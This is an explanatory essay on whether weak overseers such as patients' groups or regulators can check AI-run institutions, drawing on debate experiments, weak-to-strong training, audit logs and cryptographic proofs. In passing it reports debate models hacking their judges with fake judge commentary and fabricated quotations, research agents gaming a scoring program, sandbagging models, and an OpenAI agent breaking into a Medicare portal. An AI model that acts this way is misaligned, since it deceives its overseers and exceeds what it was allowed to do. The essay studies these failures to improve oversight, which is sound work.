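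Two conditions separated the three successes from the two failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic reported. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge working from the answer alone, and the judges checked less once a critic was present. Without a critic, between 67% and 82% of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts rested on its own checking. With one, the share fell to between 16% and 31%, and the rest of the time it mostly summarized what the critic and producer had argued. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, and there were only five pairings in total, the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

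In every pairing, including those where debate failed, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. The argument for checking relies on this advantage, but the advantage made a critic useful only when the critic also knew something the judge did not.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems, and debate now helped in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. On the original three, plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points, so the gains do not depend on the choice of measure. But the judges also accepted their critics' mistakes. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The cases the critic got wrong were probably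 also harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging was "rubber stamping".

A judge could do worse after hearing only the producer's side than after hearing no argument. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20B scored 75.0 when it saw just the answer, 68.2 after the producer defended it (consultancy), and 74.6 after a debate. Debate did better than consultancy there only because it avoided the harm done by a one-sided defense. Likewise, a volunteer may judge a denial less well after reading a contractor's fluent explanation of it than after comparing the decision directly with the file.

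One commenter objected that this is not really debate, because the critic is free to agree and has no reason to win by any means available. That could be an advantage for a patients' group, which wants a critic that reports only genuine errors. But the group would still need a strong critic, so the conclusion of the checking argument becomes that the judge can be weak if somebody else's strong system searches for the errors. That system cannot belong to the institution, because the institution could then choose how hard the critic looked and what it reported. The group might rent a commercial model to write one critique of each denial letter, which could be affordable. But it would then depend on the company that sells the model, and the contractor might be a much larger customer of the same company.

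### How well people judge debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technical subjects. For each question, people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The copies argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had existed, and half with a false one.

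Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a drop small enough to be chance. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen almost 9 points if people had just tossed a coin. The final 57.6% matches 53 right answers from 92 people, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

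The effect is more convincing when the sample includes another set of participants, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it in small groups. Accuracy across the two sets was 61.3%. Participants were also more accurate when they were confident. They gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 for 28% of judgments, and three-quarters of those were right.

Carro and colleagues then combined the individual answers into group votes. When they gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, well above guessing. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterward. A citizens' panel might therefore do best by having each member read the arguments and vote alone. It would still get about one question in three wrong, which is too many for deciding individual patients' claims, but it could help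 choose which claims to investigate properly.

Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the gap in ability between judge and debaters can be too small for debate to help or too large for the judge to evaluate the arguments. However, human judges did benefit, even though they presumably faced the largest gap. The larger models also probably knew many of the answers from their training.

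In the same figures, GPT-5.2 without any debate was right far more often than people were after a debate. A citizen who cared only about being right on these questions would have done better to accept the model's answer, but that would give up the independent check that is the purpose of having citizens judge.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this choice more directly. They told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and used questions it answered correctly 75% of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Many people already expect an institution's AI to be competent, so a procedure has to do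 more than present both sides to overcome that expectation.

### Asking the experts to agree

Weak judges may be unable to follow arguments between experts, so *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method, borrowed from human mediation, in which the experts try to settle the matter themselves. Two strong models that had given different answers looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could adopt the other's view. After up to five turns, a weak judge gave the final answer. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which one of the two models was right and the other wrong.

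| Procedure | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both models argue separately | 57.0% |
| Models try to agree | 62.1% |
| Always accept the better model's answer | 64.6% |

Cooperation did much better than debate, which did no better than choosing between the two expert models at random. But the judge contributed almost nothing to cooperation's success. When the models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always accepting the better model's answer would have done slightly better than cooperation, although an outsider would first need to know which model was better.

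Two models can also agree on the wrong answer. In 36% of its decisions during these exchanges, GPT-4o gave up a correct position for an incorrect one. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models seek the truth, and acknowledge that the procedure is vulnerable if one does not. If a contractor's model and a patients' model tried to agree about a denial, a dishonest contractor could have its model never give way, and the patients' model, if more willing to change its answer, might eventually concede. The procedure is better suited to two outside experts who share a goal than to an institution and its critics.

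### Debaters trained to win

All the results about judges so far come from models that had not been trained for these debates. An institution that faced debates regularly would have reason to train its system to win them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a small but encouraging effect in debates about stories that the judge could not read. The better a model was at winning, the more its debates helped the judge find the right answer. Training a lone consultant was less productive, partly because it had no opponent to expose its tricks.

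Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested newer models on hard mathematics problems. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, using the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In the version without a critic, the judge alone decided whether to reward each answer. The model's answers first improved and then got worse, even as its rewards kept rising. It had learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting text made to look like the judge's own commentary. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every answer.

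Adding a critic rewarded for showing that the answer was wrong largely prevented this. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the answers stayed near their best. At their peak, 74.7% of the answers were right, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model was trained against an answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training with the true answers. The 2-point gain is modest. The stability matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

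But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they expect judge hacking to be the normal outcome without such restrictions. A critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up attacking them as often as one told to make the strongest case against them, because it was rewarded only for winning.

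The critic's tricks were worst with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic made up quotations and attributed them to the solution, made false accusations in capital letters, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the producer reply made the verdicts more reliable. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but their critics had not been trained to win. Replies seem to help most when the critic may make false claims that the judge cannot easily detect.

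Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, found that debate can improve answers while making the judge's verdicts worse. They trained models on competition mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The producer's answers became more accurate than under consultancy, but the judge rejected more and more correct answers because the critic had learned to condemn every answer in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree that an answer was correct, then declare it wrong in the last turn, when the producer could no longer respond.

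A company that uses debate only to train a model might accept bad verdicts, as long as the answers improve. A regulator or patients' group does not train the institution's system, so it gets only the verdict. If its judge learned to reject sound decisions, the organization would waste time and lose credibility.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs this training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by generating many answers and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding an ordinary critic made the selected answers more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques did not measurably improve accuracy further. The experiment covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that had not trained alongside the producer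 worked no better than using none. If ordinary critics are enough, outside groups could use general-purpose models and avoid the aggressive habits that come from training to win.

A better critic would still have to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues gave one critic the true answers during training, and it readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the weak judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too erratic to learn from.

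## What does training strong models on weak supervision show about checking?

Experiments show that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. This is encouraging for anyone who can train their own model, such as a regulator with imperfect human reviewers. But it is poor evidence that a weak tool can check an institution whose models someone else trains, because the weak model in these experiments never judges the strong model's work.

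### Learning from a teacher that is often wrong

*Weak-to-strong training* means training a strong model on labels supplied by a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the people. The experiment has three steps.

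1. Train a small model, the teacher, on questions with correct answers. Then have it answer new questions. Its answers, including the wrong ones, are the weak labels.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the weak labels and measure its accuracy on further questions.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the teacher and the fully supervised model that the weakly supervised student covers:

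(weakly supervised student − teacher) / (fully supervised student − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the weakly supervised student 75% and the fully supervised model 80%, the result is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A student scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

According to Burns and colleagues, a strong student can beat its weak teacher because it already has most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the labels only have to show it which task to apply that knowledge to. Suppose a weak model sorts film reviews into favorable and unfavorable and makes scattered mistakes. If a strong model can already tell the two apart, that distinction may fit the labels better than any other simple pattern, and the model may apply it even to reviews the teacher mislabeled. But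 if the teacher marks every sarcastic review as favorable, the student can learn that mistake as part of the task.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 sets of language questions. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. Ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. That result matters more for institutions because many of their decisions also require judging quality.

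The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. A student that got everything right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right, but the students agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than that.

### Nine AI agents search for a better method

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong training. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was again to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five more days running experiments and sharing findings, and recovered 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

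One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, suggests that such gains come in large part from the student's own knowledge and consistency. Without using any labels, the method searches the student's internal activity for a dividing line between better and worse replies. The teacher's labels determine which side is better, and they help select and label the training examples. The method then adjusts the student until its answers are confident and do not depend on which reply comes first. It seems the teacher mainly has to be right often enough for its labels to pick the correct side.

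The methods worked less reliably on new problems and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it. The coding figure was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The agents' second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. The researchers also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had previously scored 0.78, but here it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out that model's preferences poorly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

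Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could work out a correct label by changing one answer and seeing whether the score rose or fell. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks.

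The agents could exploit the scoring program even though it had every correct answer. A regulator that told a contractor exactly which of its decisions had passed a test would give it similar opportunities to exploit the test.

The project also offers some direct evidence that checking is easier than producing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than coming up with them would have. But the checkers were experts with an exact measure of success, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception and flattery. It again used problems where tests chosen in advance determine success,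 partly because on other problems flawed human judgment can let an agent's errors pass.

### Where the gains shrink or disappear

A weak teacher can make a stronger student worse when it labels unfamiliar cases. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine. They trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs distorted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19, the student ended up less accurate than its teacher. Using three teachers, and learning during training how much to trust each, partly helped. On wildlife, medical and satellite images from unfamiliar settings, it raised the average share of the gap recovered from about 2% to 16%.

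A larger capability gap can also reduce the benefit. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) trained chat models on replies from weaker ones and found smaller gains when the two models were further apart in size. Plain imitation could even lower performance. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to copy an ordinary 3-billion-parameter one cut its average score on two chat tests from 35.2 to 23.4. The study's own method, which selects for better replies from the weak model, raised the score to 52.7. However, Burns and colleagues found that larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language questions and less on chess puzzles, so the effect of the capability gap depends on the task.

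Collecting more weak labels does not always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes simple mathematical models in which the student needs enough labels to learn from but, in some conditions, reproduces the teacher's errors when given too many.

Discarding doubtful labels can help a student perform nearly as well as it would under full supervision. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's answers was correct. The student then learned only from the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. In one test on general-knowledge questions, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters that was right 52.6% of the time supervised a student with 14 billion.

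| How the student was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% |
| The most trusted weak labels | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

The filter recovered about 90% or more of the benefit of correct labels in many of the settings tested, but fell well short in others. On chess puzzles, one student reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones. The network also had to learn from questions with known answers. These could come from a different test, but the network's estimates became less reliable when the type of task changed.

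Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured recovery from the student's accuracy before training, rather than from the teacher's accuracy, as performance gap recovered does. The student in the table was already far more accurate than its teacher before training on any weak labels, and its performance gap recovered would have been (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6), or 0.78. A high score on that measure therefore does not prove that the student learned much from the weak labels.

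### Teaching a model and judging its work

A teacher can train a better student without being able to check its answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student 75%, each question has two possible answers, and the two models' errors are unrelated. If the teacher rejected every answer that differed from its own, it would reject 45% of the student's answers, and two-thirds of those rejections would be mistaken. Weak models had the same difficulty when they graded stronger ones directly.

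Weak-to-strong training also requires control over the strong model. A patients' group can read a Medicare contractor's denial letter, but it cannot retrain the system that helped write it. The contractor can retrain it and also chooses the training labels. If those labels favor denial, the same methods could produce a model that is very good at finding reasons to deny requests.

Most of the students in these experiments had no reason to hide what they could do. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found that apparent deception of the weak teacher increased with the capability gap, although the study could not fully separate deception from the effects of wrong labels. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* used models that researchers had deliberately trained to underperform. Training such a model to imitate a weaker model's work and then rewarding it for good answers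 restored its full performance. This worked only if the model could not tell training from real use, because otherwise it might do well in training and underperform again afterward. An outside regulator would struggle to meet that condition, because an institution can usually tell when somebody is inspecting it.

The researchers could also measure their success because they had the correct answers. Burns and colleagues note that nobody would have these in the situation their experiments are meant to represent, where AI systems do work that people cannot evaluate. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a class of simple models, no amount of unlabeled data can replace the correct answers. Two situations can look identical to the person training the student, with the same supervisors giving the same labels, even though the student does better than a supervisor in one and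 worse in the other.

Training can only draw out information that a model has or can infer. A model may have learned a great deal about spinal injections, but no method can extract from it the fact that a particular patient had physical therapy if nobody recorded it.

### A regulator that trains its own checker

These results are most useful to a regulator that can train its own strong model. Suppose CMS asked nurses to judge 5,000 of the contractors' denials and trained an openly available model on their verdicts. If the nurses were right 75% of the time and their mistakes followed no pattern, the model might become more accurate than they are and could then review every denial. This would support the view that overseers can be less expert than the institution they oversee, but not that their tools can be much weaker, because the regulator's model might need to be about as capable as the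 contractors'.

CMS would still need some reliable answers to find out whether the training had worked. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can settle questions that unlabeled data leaves open. For example, a panel of specialists could carefully decide 400 randomly chosen cases, which CMS would keep out of the training. If the model was right on 85% of them and the nurses on 75%, the margin of error on the difference would be at most about 6 percentage points, so the improvement would probably not be due to chance. CMS would have to use these cases sparingly, because if it tried hundreds of versions of the model on them and kept whichever scored highest, the score would be misleading, as it was when Anthropic's agents picked their luckiest runs.

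The network that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used to filter labels would not work on the nurses' verdicts, because it reads the internal activity of the model that produced the labels. CMS could instead have several nurses judge each case and start the training with cases they agree on, much as Jeon and colleagues did with their weak models. This would remove some scattered mistakes, but it would not help if all the nurses misread the same coverage rule.

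The choice of training cases also matters. Appeals already provide verdicts on denials, but patients who appeal may have stronger cases or more persistent doctors than those who do not. A model trained only on appeals would face unfamiliar cases when it reviewed other denials, and Jeon and colleagues' results suggest that its accuracy could fall sharply. A random sample of all denials would cost more to label but would avoid this problem, at least until the program added new procedures. CMS would also need reviewers who do not work for the contractors, because a model trained on verdicts from the contractors' clinicians could learn to approve the errors it was supposed to catch.

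## What can an audit trail tell an outsider about an AI-run institution?

An *audit trail* is the stored record of inputs, steps and decisions from which an outsider could reconstruct what an institution did. With an audit trail, an outsider can check that nobody has changed a record since the institution made it, even using a weak tool. If the institution does more work, the trail can also show that a particular AI model produced a particular output. The trail alone cannot show that the record is complete or true, or that the decisions in it were right. Every checker described so far, including a model that CMS trained itself, would depend on such records.

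Suppose the Ohio patients' group obtains a contractor's audit trail entry for one denial. According to the entry, on March 4 the model found no record of physical therapy in the file, and on March 5 a clinician approved the denial. The group could ask four questions about the entry.

| Question | What would answer it | Is a weak tool enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record unaltered? | A fingerprint of the entry that the contractor published at the time | Yes |
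| Is it complete? | A separate list of requests, such as the doctors' own copies | Yes, if somebody outside holds the list |
| Is it true? | The physical therapist's own notes | Often, if such evidence exists and the group can get it |
| Was the denial right? | The coverage rule and, in many cases, medical judgment | Only where the rule is clear |

### Sealing a record

The fingerprints that let a laptop check a long computation come from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string that is typically 32 bytes long. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. In 1991 the researchers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described how to use such fingerprints to prove when a document existed. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If a contractor rewrites Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored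 in Wednesday's entry. Updating Wednesday's entry to match creates a mismatch in Thursday's, and so on up to the latest entry.

Anyone who has kept the latest fingerprint can detect a change anywhere in the chain. If only the contractor has it, the contractor can rebuild the whole chain undetected. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, dealt with this by publishing a fingerprint every week in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, where Surety itself could not alter it.

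A *Merkle tree* makes it easier to check one entry among many. The institution fingerprints each entry, fingerprints the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains, which it publishes. To show that a denial is among a million decisions, it supplies 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. The patient's phone combines them with the denial letter and compares the result with the published fingerprint.

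The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued these certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Somebody used them to spy on about 300,000 people, most of them in Iran. Google engineers then designed public logs, built as Merkle trees, in which anyone can look up the certificates issued for a site.

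In 2015 Google discovered that these logs listed a certificate for google.com it had never requested. Symantec, the security company responsible, investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for existing sites, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. The logs let an outsider show that the company's own investigation had missed most of the improper certificates.

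Certificate Transparency also gives companies a reason to keep the logs complete. Major browsers reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. A government could copy this by making a denial of benefits invalid until its fingerprint appeared in a public log. Patients could then check their own cases without anyone publishing medical details. The log would not reveal requests that the contractor had left unanswered, because there would be no denial to record. Outsiders would also have to compare the fingerprints they received, since a dishonest log operator could show one version of the log to patients and another to auditors.

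### Proving which model made a decision

A sealed log fixes the contractor's account of what its model did, and a cryptographic proof can confirm part of that account. The contractor first publishes a commitment, which is like a fingerprint of the model's parameters. With each decision, it supplies a proof that the committed model produces a particular output from a particular input. Many of these proofs build on the techniques behind interactive proofs, and zero-knowledge versions keep the parameters secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, fixes the parameters at publication, before any proof's random challenges, so that a company cannot choose parameters to suit the challenges.

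Checking such a proof is much faster than producing it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Producing the proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.36 seconds. The proof was 183 kilobytes.

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce proofs for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a model with 13 billion parameters. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. A single proof of the whole finished text takes far less time. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, which comes to about 13 minutes for the same answer.

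Sable, a newer proof system, takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a model with about 32 billion parameters. At that rate, one graphics chip would need 31 to 48 seconds to prove a decision that involved 2,000 tokens, and 100 chips would need four to six days to prove a million such decisions. A large contractor could afford this expense, or could prove only a random sample of decisions if the cost were too high.

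Part of the improvement comes from a faster chip, and Sable does not yet hide the model's parameters. FlashProve, another system from 2026, hides them with similar overhead per parameter in use. But its figure is for a context of 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of text, and a medical file can run to hundreds of pages. Processing long texts requires extra computation, which the proof must also cover.

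Spot checks take much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a scheme in which the producer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals the values along sampled paths through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4. The guarantee is weaker because the sample may miss an alteration that affects only a small part of the calculation.

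Even with a full proof, a contractor can still cheat. The contractor could remove the therapy notes from the file before giving it to the model. It could also run the model 20 times with slightly different instructions and submit only the run that ended in a denial, along with a valid proof of that run. To prevent this, a regulator would have to fix the instructions in advance and require the contractor to log every run. The log would need the same protection against omissions as the denials.

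### When someone can break the mathematics

Freivalds' test and interactive proofs work however capable the producer is, but hash chains and most practical proofs about AI models work only if the producer cannot break the cryptography they depend on. The producer's ability therefore still matters for these tools, although the argument that weaker tools can check stronger producers was supposed to make it irrelevant.

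One possible weakness is how proofs get their random numbers. In Freivalds' test, the producer must hand over its answer before the checker tosses any coins. A proof stored in a public log has no live checker to toss them. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the coin tosses with a hash of the producer's own messages. Changing the answer changes the hash, so the producer cannot easily tailor a false answer to it. Cryptographers usually argue that this is safe by treating the hash function as completely random, which no real function is.

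Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that this argument can fail for a standard type of proof system. For any hash function, they could write a program that contained the function and so could work out its own challenges. They could then produce a proof that passed verification but claimed an output the program never gave. They could also rewrite an ordinary program so that it behaved exactly as before but allowed false proofs. Earlier examples involved proof systems that researchers had designed to fail.

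In *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that idealized assumptions about hash functions can give people confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier considers the attack on that protocol exciting in theory but highly contrived, and does not expect it to lead to practical breaks. However, the attacker needs to write the program that the proofs are about, and an audited institution would often do so. A regulator could reduce the risk by having independent experts inspect the program, since testing its behavior would not be enough.

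A more immediate concern is that on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. They did not mention hash functions, tamper-evident logs or proofs about AI models, so their statement is not evidence that any of these is broken or safe.

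Experts had already been trying to work out which methods were involved. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive US government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography and told them to record where they used certain older methods. These included pairing-based cryptography, which relies on elliptic curves and underlies many compact proofs. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had specified the same alternatives.

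Later reports supported Valsorda's reading. On December 7 the *New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, according to Tangermann (2026) in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*. The day before, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. Abrams (2026) also reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considered the blockchain and ordinary wallets safe, so the danger may depend on how elliptic curves are used.

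Tornado Cash relies on zero-knowledge proofs, as zkLLM does. zkLLM also uses numbers suited to pairing-based cryptography, so its proofs may need different cryptography. FlashProve-Next commits to a model's parameters with hash trees, and nothing in the December announcements suggests that hash trees are weak. But replacement cryptography can also fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used AI to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was affected.

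The *Times*'s sources said that Anthropic had known about the elliptic-curve weakness since at least October. There is no evidence that anyone used it to forge an audit record. But the most capable AI developers may learn that a proof system is unsafe before its users do, and some of those developers could also supply the models that run institutions. If an institution published a hash of each proof when it made the proof, somebody who broke the proof system in 2027 could still forge new proofs, but could not pass them off as proofs from 2025 without also breaking the hash function.

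### What never reaches the overseer

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

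- **June 19:** The agent gets into the portal.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **September 11:** The agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
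- **September 15:** The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability.
- **September 19:** The prime minister's office learns of the breach, three months after it happened.

Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government then made the breach public and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response.

OpenAI's records were good enough for its staff to find one incident among billions of runs. Sealing those records would not have informed the government any sooner, because Services Australia did not know there was anything to ask for. The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records. To check that, the agency would need the supporting evidence OpenAI offered or adequate logs from its own server. The server's logs are particularly valuable because OpenAI does not control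 them.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI systems that prepare officials' work could gain the kind of control over information that some subordinates of Chinese emperors had. The emperors had the final say, but they could not read every report from a large empire. In the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried urgent military messages gradually gained the power to decide which ones the emperor saw first. In the earlier Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had contradicted him, which left the others too frightened to correct him.

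Niu sees a modern equivalent in software that finds documents, ranks them, summarizes them and drafts a recommendation. An official still signs the decision, but approving a polished draft takes much less effort than going back to the evidence. A WISeR clinician might read a summary that lists no physical therapy and never open the page with the therapy notes. To notice this, an outsider would need to know which documents the software retrieved, which it left out, and what happened when clinicians disagreed with it.

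Niu's statistical evidence is limited. Across countries from 2016 to 2024, governments with greater administrative capacity and more digital services had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. These governments may keep failures from becoming public, or they may have fewer of them. Niu presents the analysis only as a "plausibility probe", and the historical cases illustrate how the mechanism works but do not show how common it is today.

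### A record that courts believed

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows how much harm a false record can do when people trust it. Horizon, built by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of local branches from 1999. When it showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

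Some of the money reported missing had never existed. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, received £8,000 in cash, but Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 more than the branch had received. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, though the Post Office denied this for years.

Fujitsu's witnesses assured courts that the archived data was protected by checksums, which are short values computed from data to detect changes. But a checksum of the Dalmellington accounts would only have confirmed that they still recorded four deliveries. A receipt from the cash delivery van would have been more useful, and anyone could have compared it with the accounts.

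The law made it hard for defendants to challenge the records. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Much of that evidence was in Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, which sub-postmasters could not see. A group of 555 obtained the log by suing the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Of the group's £58 million settlement, about £46 million went on legal and funding costs. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of the convictions.

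The Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software, and checking its arithmetic would not have required advanced AI. The sub-postmasters had no access to the evidence and no court willing to doubt the system. A contractor that held the only copy of a patient's file would have the same advantage over the patient that the Post Office had over the sub-postmasters.

### Sampling a million decisions

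Even if the records are complete and true, an outsider still has to find out whether the decisions were right. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions and 1% of them are wrong. A random sample of 299 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, because the chance that all 299 are correct is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. At ten minutes per case, checking the sample takes about 50 hours.

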